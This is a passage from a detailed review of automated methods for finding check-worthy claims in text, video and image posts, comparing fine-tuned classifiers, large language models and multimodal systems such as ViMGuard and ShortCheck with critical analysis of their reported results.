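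The first study also translated its English test data into 114 languages. Averaged across these languages, Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher macro F1 (0.749) than the fine-tuned model (0.728), and GPT-5.2 had 0.679. The fine-tuned model took about 1.3 milliseconds per sentence and cost $0.002 per 1,000 sentences, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 1.7 seconds and cost $4.35. Full Fact collects a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, which would cost less than a dollar to process with the fine-tuned model and about $1,450 with Claude Opus 4.6.

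Models can label claims poorly even when the prompt clearly defines the labels. *When Hate Meets Facts* gave 12 open models the definitions of ClaimBuster's three labels and 1,615 claims from posts on a white supremacist forum. The best model, Olmo2-32B, agreed with the first human annotator on 59 per cent of the claims in hateful posts and 58 per cent of the rest. Cohen's kappa was 0.37 for the model and this annotator, compared with 0.49 to 0.63 for pairs of human experts. When the two disagreed, a human judge who didn't know which label came from the model sided with the annotator 78 per cent of the time and with the model 18 per cent.

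Larger models were no better, and small changes to the prompt could have large effects. Command-R-104B recognised 55 per cent of the check-worthy claims in hateful posts when the prompt contained only definitions of the labels. When an example of each label was added, it recognised 10 per cent and labelled nearly everything non-factual. The study tested only prompted open models, not fine-tuned or commercial ones, so it can't settle which approach is better.

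All these comparisons used models that are no longer the strongest. In *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol beat transformers fine-tuned on all the available labels on other tasks, such as recognising emotions in Indonesian regional languages. Current models may have a similar advantage in claim detection. Small models still have the advantage on price for a first pass over everything, since the Claude models in that study cost hundreds of times as much per decision as the cheaper system the researchers were testing.

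### Correcting a small model with labelled examples

Amatya and colleagues' main aim in the second Factiverse study was to make cheap models more accurate without retraining them. Their method calibrates a model, which here means adjusting its scores to fit human labels. For each new sentence, it finds the k most similar sentences in a set that people have already labelled, and checks how far the model's scores were off on those:

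corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the k neighbours

Human annotators label a sentence 1 if it is check-worthy and 0 otherwise. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, gave a score of 0.80 to a rhetorical debate sentence that began "It has been the policy of the United States". Suppose the sentence's three nearest neighbours were all labelled 0, but the model scored them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average error is −0.8, and adding it to 0.80 gives a corrected score of 0, so the filter drops the sentence. The neighbours' scores are invented, but the corrected score is the one in the study.

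With ten neighbours, Gemma 3 4B's weighted F1 rose from 0.568 to 0.760 on the debates and from 0.688 to 0.827 on CheckThat! data. Factiverse's fine-tuned model also improved, to 0.820 and 0.837 respectively. The smaller Gemma 3 270M gained the most, rising from 0.114 to 0.721 on the debates, but the model itself contributed little. Without neighbours, it had labelled almost every sentence check-worthy, and averaging the neighbours' labels without the model gave 0.703.

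The correction can also make a score worse, because sentences about the same subject may differ in whether they are worth checking. "I have no loans from Russia" was check-worthy, but the correction lowered its score from 0.30 to −0.33. Conversely, the method would raise the score of a lyric about a hospital if its neighbours were news sentences about hospitals, as they might be. The researchers also calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for each score, but on the debates these intervals contained the true label only 65 per cent of the time with three neighbours and 47 per cent with ten. They recommend using the intervals only as a rough guide to which decisions are less certain.

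### Searching for evidence first

The classifiers described so far rely on the text and on what the model learned in training. Li and Zubiaga's system, RAVE, searches the web before it decides whether a claim is verifiable, on the theory that this depends partly on whether good evidence is available. It picks out people, organisations, places, events and other central things in the sentence, searches Google for each, and collects short extracts from the results. Each extract gets a relevance score r, based on how close its meaning is to the claim's, and a credibility score c from 0.4 to 1.0, based on the type of website. The system combines them:

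score = 0.6r + 0.4c

A Wikipedia extract with a relevance of 0.5 and a credibility of 1.0 scores 0.70. It ranks above an extract from an unknown website with a relevance of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.4, which scores 0.58. The three highest-scoring extracts go into a prompt with their scores, and GPT-4o classifies the claim as verifiable or not.

RAVE improved results only slightly. On 251 tweets about COVID-19, it raised accuracy from 82.1 per cent with the text alone to 83.3 per cent, a difference of three tweets, and using the search engine's top three results gave the same F1. On political sentences, RAVE raised F1 from 0.664 to 0.695, but adding three random extracts raised it to 0.693. RAVE still missed almost half of the verifiable political sentences, many of which were broad statements without names or dates.

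Li and colleagues later tried a similar approach in ContextClaim, which uses summaries of Wikipedia articles. A summary can give the classifier the fact that Phineas and Ferb are fictional, which a joke tweet about them might not include. The results were uneven. One fine-tuned model, Mistral, gained 12 percentage points of accuracy on tweets but lost more than three on political sentences. The system is also poorly suited to being a first filter, which should need little computing power. It processes only about three claims a minute, so it would take nearly 80 copies to keep up with Full Fact's daily intake.

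Evidence about a sentence's subject is also a poor guide to whether the speaker means what they say. A search would find plenty of reliable material about London Bridge, which could make the nursery rhyme look more checkable. A false rumour that began an hour ago may have almost no reliable coverage, even though it is the kind of claim fact-checkers want to find.

### Familiar topics and a video game

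Giedemann and colleagues tested their four fine-tuned models in two ways. In the first, the training and test videos covered the same six topics. F1 ranged from 0.889 to 0.899 for check-worthy facts, 0.757 to 0.776 for facts that were not check-worthy, and 0.823 to 0.836 for opinions. In the second, they trained each model on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

| Topic held out of training | Macro F1, lowest to highest of four models | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
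|---|---|---|
| Views about US society | 0.784–0.798 | 0.798 |
| European Union | 0.765–0.793 | 0.793 |
| US elections | 0.738–0.768 | 0.768 |
| Migration | 0.726–0.768 | 0.763 |
| War in Ukraine | 0.752–0.770 | 0.753 |
| League of Legends | 0.690–0.721 | 0.721 |

The drop from 0.90 to 0.72 overstates the loss, because 0.90 is the score for the easiest label and 0.72 is an average over all three. XLM-RoBERTa-large's average fell from 0.837 on familiar topics to about 0.775 on the five unfamiliar political topics and 0.721 on the game *League of Legends*. Roughly half of this loss came from the topic being new, and the other half was specific to the game.

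A filter trained on politics will probably make more mistakes on an entertainment feed. The game has its own vocabulary, and its videos contain fewer check-worthy facts and more material in the category that includes jokes and personal experiences. When claims are rarer, F1 can fall even if the model's error rates stay the same. The published averages don't show whether the models missed more claims or raised more false alarms.

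One gaming topic isn't enough to separate these causes or to represent entertainment in general. People who discuss a game usually mean what they say about it, so the test reveals little about songs, dances or acted scenes. The researchers also chose videos that contained clear claims, whereas many videos in a real feed contain none. The labels may also be less reliable because the annotators had generally never played the game.

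Moving from writing to speech caused a larger drop. A classifier trained on tweets had an F1 of 0.69 on other tweets but only 0.32 on ViClaim's transcripts, where it missed four out of five check-worthy sentences. Differences in the labelling rules may explain some of the drop, but a filter that works on written posts still needs to be tested on video before anyone uses it there.

### What the words leave out

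The classifier receives song lyrics as ordinary sentences. A full transcript may contain clues such as a repeated chorus or a run of rhymes, but the transcript of a short clip may contain only one line, with nothing to show that it was sung.

Quoted speech is difficult because the speaker may not believe the quoted words. The line "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan" from the ClaimBuster debates contains a claim about what Obama said and repeats his claim about health insurance. Annotators marked it as check-worthy, but Gemma 3 4B initially scored it only 0.10. Quotations can also be hard to identify in transcripts, because someone who imitates an opponent rarely says where the quotation begins and ends. ViClaim's models also receive the sentences without speaker labels, so an argument between two characters in a skit can look like one person contradicting themselves.

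Tone of voice often shows that a speaker is being ironic. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*, cite research that found people often take sarcasm literally when they can't hear it. A filter can also make the opposite mistake and drop a real claim because the sentence is sarcastic. RAVE did this with a tweet that contrasted the public's trust in KFC's secret recipe with "suddenly you want to know what's in the Covid vaccine". The annotators considered the tweet verifiable because of what it said about KFC.

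Large language models did better on memes and satire than the smaller fine-tuned model in Amatya and Setty's study, probably because they have more general knowledge. The researchers suggest sending a sentence to a large model only when the fine-tuned model classifies it with low confidence. This keeps costs down, but a lyric that sounds like plain fact will still be misclassified if the fine-tuned model gives it the wrong label with high confidence.

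A rhetorical question can contain a claim without stating it. "Why did the ministry hide 40 deaths?" presupposes that there were 40 deaths and that the ministry hid them. Factiverse's prompt lists questions among the texts that are not check-worthy, and *When Hate Meets Facts* classes rhetorical questions as non-factual. A model that follows either rule could miss the accusation because it is phrased as a question. Rewriting the question as a statement before classifying it would help.

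Sentences may imply a claim together that none of them states alone, as in the skit about vaccinated characters. If a speaker says, "My uncle had the vaccine on Monday. We buried him on Friday," most listeners will conclude that the vaccine killed him. Under ViClaim's rules, both sentences would probably count as personal experiences, which are not check-worthy. In *MultiCW*, the models' mistakes on noisy text also tended to be missed claims with implicit or sarcastic wording. Giving a model the whole transcript may help it detect the implication, but a sentence classifier can only attach its label to one of the two sentences.

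In conversation, different speakers may each supply part of a claim. Chun and colleagues used a text-only model and 1,000 spoken dialogues to test how much the surrounding dialogue helps with verification. F1 was 0.68 when the model had the 15 seconds before each claim and 0.71 when it had the whole dialogue. Shuffling the other turns lowered both scores slightly. They also cite research on claim detection in political debates, where adding features of the speakers' voices improved the results and, in some conditions, audio-only models beat text-only models.

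## Judging a video's purpose from its pictures and sound

A transcript may not show whether a sentence came from a reporter, an actor or a singer, but a viewer would see the news desk, costume or stage and hear any music or laughter. ViMGuard, released in October 2024, relies on such cues. Kan and colleagues compare its filter to a person watching videos in a foreign language, who can tell a dance from a podcast without understanding the words.

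### Learning from hidden pieces of video

Training such a filter from scratch would take a huge number of labelled videos, and Kan and colleagues had only about 5,000. They therefore first trained a model on about 32 million unlabelled TikTok videos from 2020, using a method called masked autoencoding, which needs no labels.

Masked autoencoding trains a neural network by making it fill in gaps. Software cuts each video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a few consecutive frames, and hides most of them. (The version for still images hides about 75 per cent.) A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise them. A second network, the decoder, uses the embeddings to predict what was in the hidden blocks. Training reduces the error:

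error = average of (true value − predicted value)² over the hidden blocks

If a hidden pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the decoder predicts 0.5, that pixel contributes 0.3², or 0.09, to the error. Most of the video is hidden because the networks could fill in a few missing blocks well by copying the colours next to each gap, whereas they fill in larger gaps better if they have learned what faces, kitchens and dance moves usually look like. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and the encoder can summarise any new video.

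The same method works for sound. Software first converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, an image that shows time along the bottom, pitch up the side and loudness as brightness. A steady drumbeat appears as evenly spaced stripes, so a network that has learned about rhythm can predict a hidden stripe.

ViMGuard encodes pictures and sound separately, then joins the two embeddings end to end and passes the result to a small network, which learns from the 5,000 labelled videos to label each video "claim" or "no claim". The system can only learn to judge purpose at this last stage, because filling in gaps only requires learning how videos look and sound, and a good parody of a news bulletin looks and sounds much like a real one.

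The filter also has more access to language than the comparison with a foreign viewer implies. The soundtrack includes speech and the frames include on-screen text, and Kan and colleagues describe no step that removes either. But the filter never learns to transcribe or read, so it probably uses the rhythm of speech more than its meaning.

### From the filter to a verdict

Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribes the videos that pass the filter, and GPT-4 summarises each transcript. A search program looks for the summary's key terms in a database drawn from Wikipedia, Bing News and Google's collection of published fact-checks. GPT-4 then uses the retrieved articles to assess whether the claims in the summary are true.

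Only the spoken words reach this stage. In the TikTok video of the Beirut explosion, the claim about a missile appears only in the on-screen text, so even if ViMGuard's filter correctly passed the video, GPT-4 would have nothing to check except "it's a shame". Summarising adds another risk, since a summary of someone's breakfast routine could easily omit a passing remark about blood pressure tablets.

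### What the test measured

Kan and colleagues took most of their roughly 700 test videos from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and recorded the rest themselves. They labelled each video as misinformation or not, and compared ViMGuard with three fact-checkers that received only the transcript.

| System | AUROC | F1 | Calls to a language model or database |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViMGuard | 0.863 | 0.893 | 283 |
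| ClaimBuster's fact-checker | 0.798 | 0.813 | 734 |
| Language model from a 2023 study | 0.631 | 0.598 | 734 |
| Google ClaimReview | not reported | 0.589 | 734 |

These scores describe the final verdicts. The researchers give no error rate for the filter, but the F1 score limits how much misinformation it could have dropped. If F1 refers to the misinformation class, a score of 0.893 requires a recall of at least 0.807, even with perfect precision. The system can't flag a video that its filter has dropped, so the filter must have passed at least 81 per cent of the misinformation. It could still have dropped almost one false video in five, and we can't tell from the score how many songs and dances it let through.

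The number of calls also leaves it unclear how many videos ViMGuard's filter passed. The text-only systems made 734 calls for about 700 videos, or roughly one each. If ViMGuard's 283 calls are also counted as one per video, its filter passed about 39 per cent of the videos. But each passed video needs two requests to GPT-4 and one database search. If the count includes all three, the filter passed only about 94 videos, or 13 per cent.

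Kan and colleagues didn't test the same verifier on every video without the filter, so their results don't show how much the filter contributes to accuracy. The 2023 language model they used for comparison had neither a filter nor a database of articles, and ClaimBuster had a larger news database than ViMGuard but no large language model. The filter may well have helped, but better verification could explain some or all of ViMGuard's lead. It is more certain that the filter reduced the number of calls, though dropping videos at random would also do that.

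### Genre in place of intent

Kan and colleagues found the labelled videos by searching hashtags. They took "claim" examples from twelve hashtags, including #podcast, #news, #health and #finance, and "no claim" examples from seventeen others, including #dance, #skit, #cooking, #beauty and #diy. They then checked by hand that each video belonged in its intended category.

Checking makes the labels more accurate, but it can also lead the filter to learn a shortcut. Suppose a #cooking video warns that a common oil causes cancer. It doesn't belong among the "no claim" examples, so a checker would remove it, along with any comedy sketch tagged #news. The setting would then match the label in every remaining video, and a network could get every training example right by recognising a kitchen or a news desk, without learning anything about intent.

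An ordinary test might not reveal the shortcut, because a video's genre usually matches its purpose. The mistakes would be concentrated in videos where the two don't match, including some that fact-checkers most need to see.

A rule that treats food videos as entertainment would discard serious health claims. Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, collected 97,234 TikTok videos about food and nutrition and separated those that created unnecessary fear from the rest. Claims that a food was killing viewers or caused cancer were about 20 times as common in the fear videos as in the others. Some videos said that an ingredient was banned abroad. The researchers searched for alarming phrases as well as neutral ones such as "healthy recipes", so their collection can't show how often such claims appear under #cooking.

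Comedy causes the same problem. *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (Ancis, Fire and Tarshish, 2026) studied 16 TikTok creators who campaign against antisemitism or advocate for Jewish causes. Its model detected humour in 99 per cent of one creator's advocacy videos. An account's usual genre would also be a poor guide to a video's purpose. On another account, only 23 per cent of the videos dealt with these subjects, and the rest were mostly general entertainment.

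A stricter test of ViMGuard would hold the genre constant. For example, a cook could calmly explain a recipe in one video and, in the same kitchen and tone, claim in another that the dish cures diabetes. A filter that has learned only to recognise kitchens would treat both videos alike. So would a filter that analysed pictures and tone perfectly but had no access to meaning, because the videos differ only in their words. Better training examples can reduce ViMGuard's reliance on genre, but they can't give it access to what the words mean.

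### ShortCheck adds up several signals

ShortCheck, by Vatndal and Setty, analyzes a video's words as well as its pictures. Whisper transcribes the speech, and another program reads the on-screen text. A model called LLaVA describes sampled frames, and Llama 3 summarizes the descriptions. The system sorts the transcript, the on-screen text and the summary into categories such as "contentious issue", "hostile" and "benign". It also looks for political keywords and coded phrases, and searches a fact-checking database for evidence about any claims. The system adds points for each finding and treats a video with more than 2 points as check-worthy.

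| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Political keyword or coded phrase | 2 |
| Transcript about a contentious issue | 2 |
| Transcript in another check-worthy category | 0.5 |
| On-screen text or visual summary about a contentious issue | 1.5 each |
| On-screen text or visual summary in another check-worthy category | 0.7 each |
| Claims supported by evidence | 0.5 for the first, 0.25 for each further one |

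ShortCheck labelled the Beirut video's visual summary "contentious issue" and both its on-screen text and its transcript "hostile", although the transcript's only words were "it's a shame". If "hostile" counts as one of the other check-worthy categories, the video gets 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.7 points and passes. Without the on-screen text, it would get 2.0 and just miss the threshold.

The points have little to do with whether a video is meant to inform, though, because the scheme has no measure of whether anyone is serious. A comedy sketch about immigration could earn 2 points for its transcript and 1.5 for its pictures, the same as a news report on the subject. Music and sound effects earn no points and can make the transcript worse. ShortCheck is therefore better suited to finding risky topics for human fact-checkers than to keeping jokes away from an automated verifier.

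In Vatndal and Setty's September 2025 preprint, ShortCheck has a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.64 on the Norwegian influencer videos. In the version published that December, recall is 0.91 and precision 0.42. Only 33 of the 237 videos are check-worthy, so the higher recall means that ShortCheck found 30 of them instead of 28. The number of wrongly flagged videos rose from about 16 to 41. The published figures are probably more reliable because they are consistent with the overall accuracy and averages, unlike the preprint's. Even so, with only 33 check-worthy videos, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recall of 0.91 runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.97.

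The recall of 0.58 for the videos from fact-checking websites didn't change. The published version also reports that two annotators agreed on 96 per cent of the Norwegian videos. Since most of those videos were not check-worthy, some of that agreement would happen by chance. If both annotators called about 14 per cent of the videos check-worthy, the agreement corrected for chance is about 0.83.

Vatndal and Setty removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. The scores in this table are averages over the check-worthy and other videos.

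| Part removed | Change in recall | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | −0.076 | −0.024 |
| Keyword rules | −0.050 | −0.033 |
| Fact-checking database | −0.040 | −0.009 |
| On-screen text | −0.030 | −0.004 |
| Visual summary | −0.008 | −0.002 |

The transcript and keywords mattered most. The visual summary hardly mattered, although it took the most computing time, at 20 seconds or more per video. However, the full system's scores in this experiment match the preprint's overall results for the Norwegian set, so the experiment probably covers only those videos. The Norwegian fact-checker Faktisk had gathered them to study political trolling with phrases such as "Stem FRP" ("Vote FRP", a Norwegian party). Keyword rules would naturally do well on such videos, particularly since ShortCheck's rules draw partly on Faktisk's data. An average can also hide cases like the Beirut video, where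 one weak signal changes the decision.

The result also doesn't prove that pictures are useless. ShortCheck converts them into a short written summary before using them, and the summary may leave out details such as a raised eyebrow or an obviously fake moustache.

### What sound adds to words

The most direct evidence about sound and claim detection comes from politics. In *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data*, Ivanov, Koychev and colleagues (2023) matched 48 hours of recordings to their transcripts and trained models to rank sentences by check-worthiness. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a system ranks check-worthy sentences near the top. If a speech has two check-worthy sentences and the system ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is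 0.75. The score is the mean over all speeches and debates, multiplied by 100.

A text model scored 37.15, and the best combination of text and audio scored 38.17. Three other combinations scored between 37.24 and 37.58. The researchers give no confidence intervals. The gain of about one point could be partly luck, since it comes from the best of several attempts.

Audio alone did much worse, at 25.26. Ivanov and colleagues raised this to 29.99 by training an audio model to match the text model's internal representation of each sentence. The improvement suggests that the audio models mainly lacked information about what the words meant, which is harder to extract from sound than from a transcript. Because the recordings contain words as well as tone of voice, none of these results isolates tone.

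Audio beat text in one comparison, scoring 34.27 to 32.67 when both models were trained and tested only on Donald Trump's sentences. But a text model trained on all speakers scored 37.15 on the full test set, where Trump spoke 278 of the 291 check-worthy sentences. His voice may carry useful information, but the text model may also have just needed more training examples. Debates include little singing or acting, so the experiment can't show how well sound separates performances from assertions.

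More recent models can take in sound directly, though they don't always use it. *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026) tested six open models on the same videos in different forms, such as a transcript, still frames with audio, or a video file. On 650 clips from television comedies, removing the soundtrack lowered the F1 score for sarcasm by 0.07 to 0.16 in three of the models. On 400 videos from the platform BitChute, removing it lowered the score for hate speech by 0.10 to 0.21 in all six. The soundtrack was the models' main source for what people said, so these drops again reflect the loss of both the words and their delivery.

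Music is a purer test, and two of the models, both from Google's Gemma 4 family, failed it. They transcribed English speech well, but when Pipal and colleagues prompted them directly to check for music in the first 30 seconds of 150 news videos, they detected it in at most 2 per cent. Human coders had heard music in 72 per cent of the full videos. Some of the music may have started after the first 30 seconds, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Anyone relying on a model to detect music should first test whether it can.

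The 72 per cent figure comes from professional news videos by German, Austrian and Swiss outlets. Since most of these videos had music, a soundtrack is weak evidence that a TikTok video is entertainment. Singing, a laugh track or lip-syncing would be better evidence, but a filter would have to tell them apart from background music.

### What pictures reveal

Pictures helped most with questions about format. Pipal and colleagues found that frames with audio, compared with transcripts and on-screen text, raised the models' scores by an average of 0.36 on questions about a news video's visual set-up, such as whether a journalist was visible. For six features defined mainly by a story's content or by calls to the viewer, such as whether the story was about a conflict, average changes ranged from −0.02 to +0.08. A model's score can therefore improve a good deal with pictures even if the model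 learns mostly about genre, which is the suspected weakness of ViMGuard.

The meaning of some videos depends on what is on the screen. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, collected 1,000 social media videos that look trivial or absurd but imply a joke, a criticism or some other point. They asked models to explain each video, and a separate model compared the answers with explanations written by people. The best open model's explanation matched the human one for 61 per cent of the videos. The figure was 44 per cent for a system given only the speech and on-screen text, and 35 per cent with speech alone.

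This is good evidence that transcripts miss part of the meaning, although some of the gap may come from differences between the models the systems used. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because Wang and colleagues selected only videos with an implied meaning, whereas a filter must first detect whether a video has one. They also left out closed commercial models, which may do better.

### Asking a multimodal model about purpose

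Asking a multimodal language model what a video is for could replace the separate parts of ViMGuard or ShortCheck. A filter has to identify the poster's intent, but research on "intent" in video often addresses something else. The survey *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (Mago, Mettes and Rudinac, 2025), for example, describes the task as understanding the intent of the actors in a video, meaning the people who appear in it. Venkatagiri and colleagues also point out that viewers may take away a different message from the one the poster intended.

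Ancis and colleagues studied a task closer to the one a filter has to perform. They gave GPT-5.1 each video's caption, hashtags, transcript and written descriptions of its frames, and asked whether the video contained educational content, humour and so on. Two experts with doctoral-level training in psychology labelled a sample of 100 videos without seeing the model's answers.

GPT-5.1 agreed with the two experts about humour nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 with one expert and 0.70 with the other, compared with 0.71 between the experts. The model did poorly on educational content, which is closer to informative intent. It labelled 61 per cent of the videos educational, while one expert labelled 9 per cent and the other 22 per cent. A filter that relied on this label would pass roughly three to seven times as many videos as the experts would.

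The model is not the only reason for the poor result. The experts barely agreed with each other about educational content (kappa 0.18), even though they had definitions, examples and a decision rule. GPT-5.1 had only a short question. The sample also came from videos about advocacy, so it can't show how the model would classify an ordinary feed of songs and dances. Still, the result suggests that humour is easier to define than an intention to inform.

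Average agreement stayed at 0.40 when the frame descriptions were left out. For humour, the model reached 0.48 from the caption, hashtags and other metadata alone, and 0.63 with all the inputs. Much of its apparent ability to recognise humour may therefore come from the poster's own description of the video. That description is useful when it is honest, but someone who wants to disguise a claim as a joke can write a misleading caption.

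Shin and colleagues had better results with a narrower question and more detailed instructions. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the video itself, with its sound, and a list of ten signs of alarmist framing. Satire and videos that debunked food scares didn't count as alarmist. On videos where the two human annotators agreed, the model's kappa with them was 0.81. It caught 99 per cent of the alarmist videos, and 72 per cent of the videos it flagged were alarmist. The second figure fell to 64 per cent when the researchers included videos on which the annotators had disagreed.

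Part of the advantage over GPT-5.1 comes from leaving out disputed videos, which removes the hardest cases. The two annotators' kappa was only 0.58. Alarmist framing also has visible signs, such as warning symbols and words like "toxic", but someone can sincerely make a false claim without any of them. Still, when nobody reviews the videos a filter misses, a model that catches almost everything but flags too much is safer than one that misses more.

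Tests on other material also suggest that purpose is harder to judge than content. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (Paekivi and Karjus, 2026) found that people and models labeled perceptual and communicative features of TikTok videos fairly reliably but had more trouble with deeper symbolic meaning. The best model scored 58 out of 100 on *TAKE 85* (2026), a benchmark of questions about why the directors of 398 short films presented something in a particular way. Newer models may already do better on all these tests.

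Giving a model more kinds of input doesn't guarantee a better answer. Pipal and colleagues found that text and video led to different mistakes. Taking the right answer whenever either input produced it would have raised F1 by a median of 0.07. But when a model received both, it typically did no better than with the more useful of the two. A filter could instead judge the words separately from the video and pass a post if either check finds a serious claim. It would miss fewer claims, but it would also send each check's false alarms on to verification.

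## Reading an image and its caption together

A system that checks words and pictures separately can miss a claim that is clear only when the two are read together. Researchers have mostly studied such combinations in posts with still images, which often consist of one picture and one caption.

*Integrating Text and Image* (Kruk, Lubin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a young woman smoking. One caption makes it a picture of relaxation. Another reads, "Propaganda. No one who smokes for a long while ever looks this good," which makes the photograph an example of how pictures hide the damage that smoking does. A reader needs the photograph to see how good "this good" is, and the caption to connect her looks with that damage. Kruk and colleagues call this "meaning multiplication", a term they take from John Bateman's work on text and images.

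### Sorting Instagram posts by purpose

To see whether software could recognise such combinations, Kruk and colleagues collected 1,299 public Instagram posts and defined eight intents. "Informative" posts relay information in factual language, and "entertainment" posts use art, humour or memes. The other six intents are advocating a cause, promoting something, showing oneself off, expressing feelings, attacking people and trying to shock. The researchers merged the last two into a single "provocative" category for labelling. Two of them agreed on a label for each post and removed posts they couldn't agree on, which may be why the published counts add up to only 1,104.

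Their model used one neural network to turn the image into an embedding, or vector, and another to do the same for the caption. It converted both vectors to the same length, added them together and calculated a score for each intent from the sum:

score = w · (image vector + caption vector) + b = w · image vector + w · caption vector + b

Here w is a list of weights for one intent, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The second form of the equation shows that the image contributes the same amount to the score whatever the caption is, so the model can't represent how one changes the meaning of the other.

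Suppose a model rates a post for irony by scoring its photo and caption separately and adding the two scores. "Lovely weather" is sincere under a photo of a sunny beach and ironic under one of a flooded street, while "Awful weather" is the reverse. The two ironic posts together contain the same photos and captions as the two sincere posts, so both pairs have the same total score. The model therefore can't score both ironic posts higher than both sincere ones.

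The model could still gain from having two sources of clues. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Intent | Image only | Caption only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 77.0 | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| Entertainment | 69.0 | 78.6 | 80.5 |
| Provocative | 85.5 | 84.1 | 90.0 |
| Average of all seven | 76.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 |

Adding pictures helped on average, but the model recognised informative posts best from the caption alone. There were only 119 of these posts, so the small drop from 93.9 to 92.8 with pictures added may be chance. The high scores may also depend a lot on how the researchers found the posts. They took informative posts from accounts such as news websites and looked for entertainment under hashtags such as #meme. A model could do well by recognising news writing, much as ViMGuard could by recognising a news desk, but it would then misclassify a joke written as a news report.

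The model often gave the "entertainment" label to posts with other purposes. Kruk and colleagues suggest that "perhaps to some extent all posts have a goal of entertaining". If they are right, a post's being entertaining is a poor reason to drop it from fact-checking. Their labels allowed only one intent per post, so they can't record that a post both informs and entertains.

Changing the caption could change which intent the model predicted. It classified a portrait of the British royal family as entertainment with the caption "the royal family", and as an expression of feeling with the caption "my happy family". But the probabilities of these predictions were only 0.25 and 0.24, not much higher than those of the next most likely intents.

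These results are now mostly of historical interest. The model was trained on about a thousand posts, and its networks encoded far less general knowledge than later multimodal language models.

### How much pictures add to claim detection

Detecting whether a post makes a claim is a different task from detecting its purpose, and adding images at first improved claim detection very little on average. *MM-Claims* compared BERT, a text transformer fine-tuned on tweet text alone, with ALBEF, a model fine-tuned on the tweet text, the image and any words printed on the image. BERT correctly classified 80.9 per cent of tweets as containing a claim or not, and ALBEF 81.4 per cent, a difference of about three tweets in a test set of 585. The best image-only model reached 70.0 per cent, while giving every tweet the more common label would have scored 62.7 per cent.

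The average combines two groups of claims with very different results. For 111 claims, the image showed part of the claim or evidence for it. BERT found 56 per cent of these and ALBEF found 76 per cent. For another 145 claims, the image was irrelevant, and both models found a little over 82 per cent. ALBEF probably also mislabelled more tweets without claims as claims, since finding about 20 extra claims would otherwise have raised its accuracy by more than half a point.

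Much of the useful information in a picture may be the text printed on it. About a third of the images in *MM-Claims* had at least five words on them, and sometimes those words were the tweet's main message. The ALBEF model detected 76 per cent of the claims with relevant images when it received the printed words separately, and 70 per cent when it didn't.

*Overview of the CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness* (Alam, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition task on tweets with images. Seven teams entered. According to *Z-Index at CheckThat! 2023* (Tarannum, Hasan and colleagues, 2023), the best English entry had an F1 of 0.712 for check-worthy tweets, compared with 0.474 for the organisers' baseline. Tarannum and colleagues' own entry, which combined BERT with a standard image-recognition network, scored 0.495. The winning team extracted the words printed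 on the images and analysed them together with the tweet.

The following year, Fraunhofer researchers Frick and Steinebach improved on the winning system in *Improved identification of check-worthiness in social media data through multimodal analyses*. They had a multimodal model describe each image in a paragraph and added this description as a third input. They then tested different combinations on the competition's 736 test tweets.

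| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet text | 0.852 | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| Text and image description | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.740 |
| Text and words printed on image | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.750 |
| All three | 0.789 | 0.744 | 0.766 |

The text-only version found 161 of the 277 check-worthy tweets and wrongly passed 28 others. With all three inputs, the system found 206 and wrongly passed 55. The images may not account for the whole gain, because the text-only version passed fewer tweets overall and would also have found more check-worthy ones with a lower threshold. The gain nearly disappeared on an older set of 350 tweets, only 116 of which had an image that the researchers could retrieve.

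### When the wording gives the answer away

A harder test would use posts whose text alone doesn't show whether they are worth checking. In *HINTSOFTRUTH* (2025), van der Meer, Korshunov and colleagues tried to build one from about 27,000 image-text pairs, some real and some generated by AI. They took the real check-worthy pairs from material that fact-checkers had investigated, and the others from collections of image captions and from Reddit.

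Small models were fine-tuned on the CheckThat! tweets, then tested on other CheckThat! tweets and on the new real pairs. Pixtral, a multimodal language model with 12 billion parameters, received only instructions, with no fine-tuning.

| Model | Input | Accuracy on CheckThat! (%) | Accuracy on real HintsOfTruth pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-large | Image | 68.6 | 56.1 |
| TinyBERT | Text | 72.4 | 77.5 |
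| BLIP2 | Both | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| Pixtral | Both | 58.8 | 91.8 |

Pixtral did worst of these four on the tweets and best on the new pairs. TinyBERT, which has only 14 million parameters and processes only text, beat BLIP2 on the new pairs. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the value of pictures remains uncertain, but their choice of examples makes it hard to tell whether pictures help. One check-worthy text begins "photograph shows a tsunami", while a text in the other class describes a man in a black hat taking a picture in the street. Most readers could tell from the text alone which one a fact-checker had investigated. The researchers also found that text models mainly learned to recognise writing that didn't sound like a claim.

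For posts from Reddit, the researchers used image-text pairs in which someone had swapped the image so that it no longer fitted the text, and labelled them not check-worthy. But a real photograph with a false caption is one of the most common forms of image-based misinformation. A filter trained on these examples may learn to drop mismatched pairs, including some of the posts that fact-checkers most want.

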